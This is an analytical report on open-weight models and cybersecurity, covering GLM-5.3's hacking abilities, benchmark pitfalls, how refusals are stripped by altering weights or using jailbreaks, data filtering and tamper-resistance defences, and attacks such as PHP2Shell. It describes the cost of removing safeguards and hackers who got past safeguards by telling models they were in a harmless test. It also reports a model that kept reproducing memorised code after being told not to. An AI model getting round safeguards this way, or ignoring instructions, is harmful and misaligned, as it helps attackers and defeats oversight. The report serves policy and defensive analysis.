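According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained the model by placing it in simulated workspaces, letting it attempt long tasks and rewarding success. The developers could not build enough workspaces by hand, so AI agents built many of them. A separate grading agent first checked that each task was solvable, and its verdict counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Hacking suits this kind of training well because an exploit either works or fails, which gives a clear signal.

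GLM-5.3 did less well on tests of general knowledge, which fits this explanation because a model mostly picks up that knowledge in the initial training run. Vincenzo Iozzo found a similar pattern when he tested earlier models on finding bugs. GLM-5.1 has the same base as GLM-5 but matched Anthropic's Opus on all his tests. *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* concludes that post-training matters more than the design of the model.

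Followers also save effort by learning from other developers. They can copy published methods, and even when a leader keeps its methods secret, launching a model shows that a skill is achievable, so followers know where to concentrate. They can also train on the outputs of a leader's model, a method called distillation, and so get some of the benefit of the leader's computing without paying for it. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, so outsiders cannot tell whether, or how much, distillation contributed.

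Finally, the published figures measure the lag from the day a leading developer announces a model, though the developer may already have been using it internally. The lag would be longer if counted from the end of training. That difference matters little to outside defenders, because their head start begins only when they get access.

### Where the measurements mislead

A developer's own benchmark results can overstate a model's ability, because developers can train for particular benchmarks and public test problems can end up in training data by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But when CAISI tested it on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker even than Opus 4.6. PortBench may require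 a different kind of coding, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own comparison.

Easy benchmarks also make a lag look shorter. On the three mathematics tests that CAISI used, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three closed models all scored 95 per cent or more. These tests cannot show which model is ahead, and including many like them in an average narrows the gap between the models' overall scores.

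GLM-5.3's test results are also harder to interpret because the model remembered some of the code. Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had seen much of this code in training and could reconstruct it, which contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some runs the memorised code gave it an early clue, and in others it only confirmed a suspicion, so the model might still have succeeded in some of these runs without it. But comparing an altered program with a remembered original is much easier than finding a flaw that was already in the original. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so.

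Irregular saw closed models use memorised code too, so this problem casts more doubt on how good all these models are at finding new flaws than on the lag between them. Cutting off internet access during a test does not prevent it, because the code is already in the models' weights.

Other errors make open-weight models look weaker than they are. UK AISI did not tune its set-up for each model and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models' best performance. Leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommends lowered GLM-5.2's scores on CAISI's mathematics tests by 5 to 10 per cent. The harness, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, can have a larger effect. Iozzo found that open-weight models trailed Opus on harder programs but that a good harness closed most of the gap. A lag measured with a basic harness in the month of release may therefore shrink as users improve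 the software around the same weights.

In AISLE's claim about the Mythos flaws, the small open models were given only the pieces of code that contained the flaws. Searching a whole program is much harder, so the claim does not show that there was never a lag. Suppose a program has 20,000 functions (self-contained blocks of code), five of them with a serious flaw, and a small model flags 90 per cent of flawed functions but also 5 per cent of sound ones. It would find four or five real flaws among about 1,000 false alarms.

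Much of the work of finding software flaws is separating real ones from false alarms. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that one CyberGym exercise produced 759 crashes, of which people confirmed only 9 as previously unknown flaws. To show that small models could have found the Mythos flaws unaided, an evaluator would have to give each model the whole program and the same budget, and count the false alarms.

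In June, Axios reported, AISLE made a different claim, that the AI system it sells outperformed Mythos in several tests. If the claim is right, it is stronger evidence about harnesses than about small models, and attackers could build a similar harness around downloaded weights.

All of these figures also depend on what developers decide to publish. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, the strongest open-weight model according to July's tests would have been Kimi K3, which produced no complete exploit on ExploitBench. Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek have since become more cautious about what they release. If others do the same, Chinese developers could match Astra early in 2027, but no comparable model would be available to download until one of them published it.

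## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

A short lag would matter much less if developers could publish a model's weights and still keep the model from helping attackers. Refusals, filters and monitoring do not achieve this. Researchers have had more success leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but mainly in biology.

### Why refusals are fragile

Safety training comes after a model has learned most of what it knows, and mostly leaves that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier study that calls the effect of such late training a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Someone who holds the weights can therefore remove the refusals without teaching the model anything new.

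Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even by accident. Companies often fine-tune a model on their own documents, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which harmless training of this kind had that effect.

Developers can publish filters along with the weights, and an honest company building a product on the model may well want them. But whoever runs the model decides whether to switch the filters on, and the developer can't monitor downloaded copies.

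### What open-weight models refuse as published

Many people use a model without modifying it, so its refusals still have some value, though models differ widely in how reliably they refuse. In 2025 CAISI tried publicly known jailbreaks on three DeepSeek models and four American ones. TechRepublic reported that the DeepSeek models gave detailed harmful answers in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American models. The American group included OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public, so open weights alone do not explain DeepSeek's poor result. Outsiders can also strengthen a published model's safeguards. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

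Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better than the DeepSeek models on some tests. In 2026 CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with openly malicious or unauthorised purposes. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on 10 tasks that required it to develop an exploit. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

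GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The hacking result is starker than CAISI's, but the two are consistent if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, did not state a harmful purpose. In that case, GLM-5.2 would refuse requests that state a harmful purpose and comply with most others.

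In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack on its systems after closed models had refused. If Z.ai had trained the model to refuse all such work, defenders would have lost a useful tool, while attackers could still have removed the refusals. CAISI left the refusals in place for its tests, so it regards its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### What it cost to remove GLM-5.3's refusals

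The two weeks of safety work before GLM-5.3's release did not make its refusals hard to get around. After the release, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tried three simple ways of getting the model to help with cyberattacks in simulated settings. It complied in 64, 92 and 100 per cent of attempts. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, notes that they tried each method 50 times, so the lowest figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The percentages measure how often the model complied, not how often an attack would have worked.

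The same approaches did not succeed against Claude with its safeguards on. But two of them need access that Anthropic does not give its customers, so their failure reflects the benefit of keeping weights closed. Only the approach that worked 64 per cent of the time on GLM-5.3 also tested how well Anthropic had trained and protected its model.

Anthropic made the version of GLM-5.3 that always complied by altering the model's weights to remove refusals. The original model refused more than 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests, and the altered one refused 2 to 12 per cent, depending on the benchmark. Kumari gives about 3 and 2 per cent for two of the three benchmarks. Tom's Hardware gives 6 per cent overall, which is the average if the third benchmark came to 12. According to Vonk, the altered model did as well as the original on science questions. This suggests that an attacker could remove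 the refusals without making the model less capable, though it could have lost some hacking skill that science questions would not reveal.

Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of GPU time, which it valued at $4,400. It estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200. Tom's Hardware links the $4,400 figure to GLM-5.3 Flash, which is less than half the size of the full model. If this is right and cost rises in proportion to size, altering the full model would cost about $10,000.

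Running the altered model may cost more than making it. Tom's Hardware estimates that an attacker who rented eight Nvidia H200 chips for about $30 an hour would need eleven and a half days and $8,422 to generate 100 million tokens, and suggests that this expense may be the biggest obstacle for criminals. But the estimate assumes only 100 tokens a second, and a server that handles many requests at once can produce far more for the same rent. At Z.ai's own prices, UK AISI paid about $46 for the same number of tokens from GLM-5.2, which has the same base model. Many of those tokens were probably input, which is cheaper than output, but the difference is large enough that $8,422 still looks too high.

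Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machine, points out that Anthropic gains commercially if customers believe closed models are safer, but accepts the finding. Others have confirmed the basic result, since altered versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release.

### Altered models in circulation

Once someone has altered a model and shared it, others can use it without repeating the work. In 2024, Hugging Face listed about 600 models labelled "abliterated", a common term for models altered to remove their refusals. By May 2026 it listed over 6,000, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. In October, CBS News found more than 8,000 under the same search term.

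These are counts of listings, and many may be copies of the same model in different sizes or formats. They do not measure how many people use the models or how capable the models are. They also exclude models altered in other ways, although WXXI News cites research suggesting that those are less common on the site. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

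One reason for the growth is that free software now automates most of the work of removing safeguards. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that this used to require a senior specialist at a leading AI company. With the new tools it can take only a few minutes, presumably for models much smaller than GLM-5.3.

Because people run these models on their own computers, evidence of how they use them is anecdotal. WXXI News mentions pornography, a discussion of scam calls on a cybercrime forum, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. Security researchers and police can also use these models, for example to simulate a terrorist attack. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and is working to keep the tool available if platforms take altered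 models down.

The harm is clearer with image generators. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Platforms can limit access to models trained for harmful purposes, but not to copies people already have.

### When closed models' safeguards fail

People have also used popular closed chatbots to plan mass violence and make sexual deepfakes of children, WXXI News reported. The lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies used closed models too, and got them to help mostly by rewording his requests. If the developer of a closed model notices such misuse, it can still add a filter, retrain the model, ban the account or withdraw the service.

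With open weights, even a developer that learns of a safeguard failure can do little to fix the copies already in use. In September 2026 Mindgard broke through the safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6 after a week's work, CBS News reported. The model then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot AI about the failure but had received no reply.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

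If a model has never learned something dangerous, an attacker gains much less by removing its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from EleutherAI and UK AISI, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the data, and others on data filtered to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon.

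The full filter worked in two steps:

1. A simple program searched every document for terms from a list based on about 24,000 documents about sensitive biology. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training phase had fewer than two of these terms, and the filter kept them.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and judged from the content which ones to remove. This saved harmless texts that happened to use words such as "pathogen".

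Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second step and removed every document the word search had flagged.

The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering had no noticeable effect on their abilities outside biology.

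The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, whereas attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred.

This is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is less protection than it sounds, because each attempt took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $130 at the rental price Tom's Hardware gives. Retraining a frontier model would cost far more, but an attacker with several thousand dollars could still go well beyond what the researchers tried on these small models.

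Filtered models can also use dangerous information that someone gives them. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the summary of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such papers itself, though the researchers point out that a person could use the same tool without the model. The researchers also trained models on false statements about biology, but this gave no clear benefit and often increased the models' scores on the test.

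The experiment tested factual knowledge in small models, so it does not settle whether a filtered frontier model could still help someone plan or carry out laboratory work. Casper and colleagues add that larger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example. They also cite a test on gpt-oss in which one version of filtering was ineffective, so results depend on how the filtering is done.

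### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering seems to work best when developers can remove a whole field of science or engineering. Knowledge about dangerous viruses is fairly self-contained, and a company that wants help with its accounts or website doesn't need it. But hacking relies on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming, since fixing a flaw takes most of the knowledge needed to exploit it. Casper and colleagues therefore treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive skills.

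Filtering training text cannot stop a model from learning through practice, as GLM-5.3 did in post-training. Tencent filtered Hy4's training data, which may make the model less useful to attackers at first. But if Hy4 is good at programming, someone with its weights might be able to train the missing skills through similar practice.

### Training models to resist changes

In 2024 researchers proposed several ways to make safeguards survive further training. One method, TAR, exposes a model to simulated tampering during training so that it learns to stay safe after being tampered with. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal calculations when a harmful topic comes up and leaves them unchanged on harmless topics. Latent adversarial training disturbs the internal calculations to provoke unwanted behaviour and trains the model not to produce it.

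O'Brien and colleagues cite two later studies which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. In their own experiments, further training on ordinary text unrelated to weapons quickly disabled circuit breaking. Companies often fine-tune models on ordinary text, so they could disable this safeguard by accident.

Circuit breaking was more useful when combined with data filtering. It stopped filtered models from using dangerous information in the documents they were given, which filtering alone could not do. Models with both defences also withstood a wider range of attacks than models with only one. But every version failed when the researchers both trained it further on the filtered-out biology and gave it relevant documents.

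Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them too much trouble. That is hard to achieve for a popular model. If a new method raised the cost of removing refusals from $1,200 to $120,000, most amateurs would give up, but a single well-funded group could still do it and share the modified model with everyone.

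### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that cannot rely on refusals can test how dangerous the model would be without them. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described how the company did this before it released gpt-oss. OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it used capture-the-flag challenges, which are security exercises in which the model has to break into a program to find hidden text.

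OpenAI's researchers then compared the specially trained gpt-oss with other models. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have increased biological capabilities slightly but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights, because even a badly misused gpt-oss would stay below the "High" level and add little to what people could already download.

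This is a much better basis for a decision than testing a model with its refusals in place. But OpenAI set the threshold itself, and its result is the worst case only if no attacker ever does better than its researchers. Attackers can use training methods and harnesses invented after the release, so a developer needs to leave a margin for later improvements.

Releasing GLM-5.3 would have been harder to justify by the same comparison with existing open-weight models, because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on a benchmark where Kimi K3 built none. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it did not test a version with the refusals removed, so it may also have missed some of what an attacker could get the model to do.

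### Open problems and present options

Casper and colleagues, four of whom work at UK AISI, list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas:

- **Training data:** Developers need filters that work across languages and in images as well as text. They also need to know whether a model can work out something dangerous from harmless documents, and whether removing one subject damages its abilities in others.
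- **Training methods:** Researchers have yet to find a way of making harmful changes expensive without making the model worse at ordinary tasks.
- **Evaluation:** Tests should measure what a model can do after the kinds of tampering that real attackers would use.
- **Staged deployment:** Developers need ways to learn about unexpected uses from partial access, while they can still change their plans.
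- **Tracing:** Nobody can reliably follow where copies and altered versions go or how people use them.

Progress is slow partly because developers often do not publish how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to filter it. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell why a filter worked for one model and failed for another.

Developers of open-weight models can already filter biological data, but they have to choose to do so early. If they discover after a long training run that the filter missed something, they may have to retrain the model from scratch. They can also alter a model themselves before release, as OpenAI did, to find out what an attacker could get from it. They can give selected partners access before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and they could extend that access beyond Z.ai's two weeks.

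These steps can make a release safer, but none reliably prevents attackers from using a model that is already good at hacking. If tests show the model is too dangerous without its refusals, the developer has to keep the weights private, at least until defences improve.

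## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

When a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. Which side gains more depends on how quickly each can get results from it. The answer for software may not hold for biology, where defenders cannot send everyone a patch over the internet.

### Four steps each

Attackers have to find a flaw, write an exploit, deliver it to a victim, and keep access long enough to steal data or shut something down. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix, distribute it, and get users to install it. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

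| Attacker's step | Time AI saves | Defender's step | Time AI saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A lot | Find | A lot |
| Exploit | A lot, from weeks to hours | Fix | Some, but people still review and test |
| Deliver | Some | Distribute | Little so far |
| Persist | Some in simulations, unclear in practice | Install | Little so far |

Attackers and defenders can both search public code, but a developer can search its own code before releasing it. Mozilla's engineers did this with Mythos Preview, using a harness that automatically tested each suspected flaw. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) reports fewer than 15 false alarms, mostly because the model had changed a setting to make the flaw work. Mozilla plans to scan each code change as programmers submit it.

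Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that making flaws easier to find will favour defenders in the long run. An attacker needs only one flaw and can put months of expert work into finding one that automated tools have missed. If machines can find everything an expert can, developers can find those flaws too, and the attacker gains much less from a long search. The argument is convincing for a company like Mozilla, but it assumes that someone repairs what the machines find. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox fixes. According to Jacobs, in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, executives at some large technology companies expect to reassign thousands of engineers for months to do similar work, which volunteer projects cannot do.

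Attackers save the most time at the second step. For *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic gave its models recent security patches and asked them to identify and exploit the flaws the patches repaired. From 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built eight that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the computer. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model produced its first working demonstration of a Windows flaw in 31 minutes and that the slowest of the eight exploits took 5.7 hours. With their safeguards off, Anthropic's public models could also build exploits, but fewer.

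Some real attackers already work at this speed. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and one in Marimo, a programming tool, less than ten hours after disclosure. Digital Today does not say whether the attackers used AI.

An exploit still has to reach a victim and get past other defences. Help Net Security reported that in Irregular's simulated networks, GLM-5.3 used a first foothold to reach internal services, moved between machines and wrote its own tools for extracting data. But it failed to complete most of the scenarios. Mythos Preview repeatedly tried to break out of Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, using a technique that had worked for outside researchers in earlier years. Every attempt failed because Mozilla had since changed the design. In July 2026 Saxe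 pointed out that reports by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) mostly described attackers using AI to improve existing methods, especially reconnaissance and deception.

The defender's last two steps are slow for reasons that a better model does not remove. Companies test patches to avoid crashing their own systems, and many patches require downtime. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use AI agents to find and repair flaws in running software without waiting for the vendor. This could save weeks, but an organisation would then depend on patches the vendor had never tested.

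### The interval before a patch arrives

Publishing a fix tells attackers where the flaw was. In open-source software, the fix is often visible in the public code before users get the new version. Roughly,

time exposed = time from visible fix to installation − time to write an exploit

For the Firefox patches that Anthropic studied, the median time between a fix becoming visible and its release was 19 days. Suppose a user installs the release two days later, 21 days after the fix became visible. An exploit that takes a month to write comes too late, but one that takes two days leaves the user exposed for 19 days. Even an instant exploit would add only two more days of exposure, so attackers have little left to gain from writing exploits faster. Defenders can still shorten the time between the visible fix and the user's update. Anthropic notes that Mozilla recently moved its small updates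 from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which in this example would cut the exposure to about a week.

Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this interval. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) explains that the researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and access to the code changes Mozilla had published since. The model built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, in 12 to 48 hours per version. The attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user just visited a web page. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the study under 29 October 2026 and puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

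The six successes are not fully independent, because each used the same previously unknown flaw to escape the sandbox, combined with flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the public code. Mozilla fixed the sandbox flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed, although they warn that a better model might succeed.

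Mozilla has responded by making its fixes reveal less to attackers. Thomas writes in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla wants to avoid publishing fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at the same time, so that an attacker who works out one flaw gets less help with the next. Mozilla already waits until users have the patch before publishing some of the tests that would reveal how to trigger a flaw.

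### April's predictions and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and warned that such capabilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers exploits for essentially all software and that there would be chaos. On 10 April Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

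Lambert later cited Anthropic's and Wiblin's statements as examples of exaggerated language, and Mowshowitz's as more reasonable. Anthropic's statement is the hardest to test because the company gave no date and said only what could happen.

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and its weights have been public since 28 August. Kumari reports that in tests, it helped Anthropic's researchers find exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software on network devices. But no public report in the two months after the release appears to attribute a real attack to GLM-5.3.

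In early October Lambert concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. He argued that people who warned of disaster had made a falsifiable prediction, and that the evidence from GLM-5.3 so far counted against that prediction.

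A quiet September counts against predictions of immediate collapse, but it is weak evidence about what would have happened with wide access in April, because defenders had since had almost five months to prepare. Some, including Mozilla, had used that time well, although most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unpatched.

GLM-5.3 may also have been a weaker test than Lambert assumed. On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that the model matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on its index of hacking ability. That would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are closer on some individual tests, so the comparison is uncertain.

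A month is also short for this purpose, because criminals need time to adopt a new model and victims need time to notice a break-in. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, says in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later.

### What people disclosed in October

The number of reported flaws was rising well before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Ullrich's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft disclosed 622 in its monthly update on 14 July, and that attackers had already exploited two of them. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites an Epoch AI chart of reports by large technology providers and open-source projects. A few years ago they might have reported a couple of dozen critical flaws a month, and now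 they typically report 600.

Several serious problems then became public within a few days of one another in October. Sundararajan's *Black October* says security specialists gave the month that name because the incidents came so close together. A researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian company that issues certificates for websites, had used keys that were far too weak. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that such a key should be 116 digits long and that one of eMudhra's was "4". GitLab, which hosts software projects, fixed a flaw that affected 12 years of releases and had the highest possible severity score. Oracle fixed a serious flaw in the programming language Java.

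Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, caused the most alarm. Together called PHP2Shell, they could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. Researchers had known about the possibility for years, by some accounts since 2004, but nobody had found a practical way to exploit it. UA.News' *CISA confirms exploitation of two critical PHP vulnerabilities* says PHP's maintainers had therefore left the flaws unfixed. In 2026 the security company Calif found a working method with OpenAI's models, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found one with Google's models.

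The AI models made an old and apparently harmless flaw dangerous by supplying the missing exploit. Other projects have probably also left flaws unfixed because they seemed too hard to exploit, and may now have to reassess those flaws.

The discoverers reported the flaws to the maintainers privately, but the details got out early. On 20 October the PHP Foundation announced that a patch was coming. Someone accidentally released a video demonstrating the flaws, and others worked out the method from it. A security company then published its version of the fix six hours early. By the time the official patch followed on 21 October, several governments had taken websites offline. Defenders had found a working exploit first, but they lost much of their lead while distributing the fix.

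### What attackers exploited

Attackers began trying to exploit the PHP flaws before most people knew about them. Amazon's decoy servers, which it runs to attract attackers, recorded the first attempts on 17 October, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who counted thousands of attempts before the public announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and then millions.

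On 23 October the security company CrowdStrike said it had seen testing, probing and failed attacks but no successful one. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical* reports CrowdStrike's explanation that an attacker has to adapt the public demonstration code to each target's version of PHP and the software around it. Another company, Hunt.io, told Reuters on 22 October that the criminals it tracked seemed not to have a working tool yet. Prince had heard of actual compromises, but only anecdotally. Palo Alto Networks first reported that attackers had used the flaws to breach a European government, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how they had got in.

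On 26 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added both flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies three days to fix them. CISA named no victims. A security researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded attackers running code on decoy servers, so the method works at least where conditions suit the attacker. By the end of October there was good evidence that attackers were exploiting the flaws, but little public evidence of serious damage.

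Nearly a week after the disclosure, the company Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services with a fixed version, 32.5 million without one, and another 60 million that showed no version number. Some of the apparently vulnerable services may have been safe, because suppliers sometimes add a fix without changing the version number. About three quarters of the updates had come on two days, 22 and 23 October. The pattern suggests that attentive administrators patched at once and many others did not react at all, so even a long head start would have left many old systems exposed.

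A late patch may also fail to remove an attacker who is already inside. The attacker can steal passwords, or the tokens that keep users logged in, and use them to get back in after the administrator has fixed the original flaw. CISA therefore told agencies to look for signs of compromise as well as install the patch.

### Which models were involved

Separating the evidence of an attack from the evidence that a model helped with it makes the October incidents easier to judge. The table also includes two attacks that people discussed at the same time.

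| Event | Evidence of an attack | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Many attempts; CISA confirmed exploitation | Defenders found the method with closed models; no model linked to the attackers |
| GitLab flaw | None reported that week | Probably helped to find the flaw |
| Weak eMudhra keys | None reported that week | Possibly helped to find them |
| Break-in at LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models | Confirmed breach | No attacking model named |
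| Malicious updates for AOMEI's backup software | Confirmed, from April to July | No attacking model named |
| Attacks on 400 Latin American financial institutions | Reported by The Information | Models from Anthropic, Moonshot AI and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) |

We can therefore learn little about open weights from most of these events. The attackers who tried to exploit the PHP flaws could start from demonstration code on the internet and may not have needed AI. CISA did not identify them. The AOMEI attack began months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, going by the dates in Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?*

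The Latin American case is the most relevant because the hackers used Kimi, whose weights Moonshot AI publishes. They also used a model from Anthropic, which does not publish its weights. According to Mother Jones, the hackers largely automated the attacks and got around some safeguards by telling the models they were in a harmless test. Mother Jones does not report how much each model contributed, or whether the hackers ran Kimi on their own machines or through Moonshot AI's service.

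Closed models had helped with large attacks before. In September 2025 a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese government used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations (Fox Business, *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*). Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though only a few of the attacks succeeded. China denied involvement. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims.

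Cases like this become public partly because the developer of a closed model can see misuse and report it. Investigators may therefore trace more attacks to closed models even if attackers use open-weight models just as often.

### How the October events changed minds

When Nathan Lambert revisited his claim on 30 October, he largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and he stressed that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works at great expense. He gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe.

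He also noted that the chaos had so far mostly affected people who run large digital services, and that this could change. He thinks Epoch AI's Firefox attack illustrates why a flaw does not lead straight to harm, since the attacker must still bring people to the malicious page. But criminals have long experience of getting people to click on links, so this step offers less protection than the difficulty of writing the exploit once did.

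All seven security professionals interviewed for Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* expected more disruption, but they too disagreed about whether attacks would multiply. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, said the flaws that AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to use. Prince predicted "a couple years" of constant alarms, followed by a safer internet once people had repaired the old flaws. Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the first part of his prediction but not the second.

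Leaders of the closed developers sounded more pessimistic. UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who no longer thought all the bugs could be fixed. Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, said there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that governments might have to monitor the whole internet and perhaps repair other people's servers. This would help with the millions of neglected systems that Censys counted, but would also give governments access to private machines without their owners' consent.

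The evidence so far fits Prince's forecast best. AI has made it faster to find and exploit flaws, but well-staffed defenders have kept up in most of the cases that became public. Small organisations and neglected servers are much more vulnerable, and a model that any criminal can run would harm them first.

### Why biology may differ

Dario Amodei disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more, using biology as his counterexample. He argued that an attack could be quick, while building a defence takes years. Software defenders can copy a patch at almost no cost. To defend against a new disease, people have to detect the outbreak, then develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or treatment and give it to patients one at a time. AI may speed up vaccine design, but it does much less to speed up trials, manufacturing and delivery to patients.

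A contagious disease also spreads without further work by the attacker. Suppose infections double every five days and nobody changes their behaviour. In the 100 days that even a very fast vaccine programme might take, infections would double 20 times, roughly a millionfold increase. People would change their behaviour, and most pathogens do not spread like this, but the example shows why a delay of a few months in responding matters more than for most software flaws.

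More defenders also need the dangerous skill in cybersecurity than in biology. Hundreds of thousands of organisations have software to protect and could benefit from a model that writes exploits. Far fewer laboratories need detailed help with modifying pathogens, few enough that a developer could check them one by one. Trusted access is therefore less of a burden in biology, and the argument that defenders need open weights is weaker there.

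The asymmetry matters only if AI helps someone make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* provides some direct evidence on this. It reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

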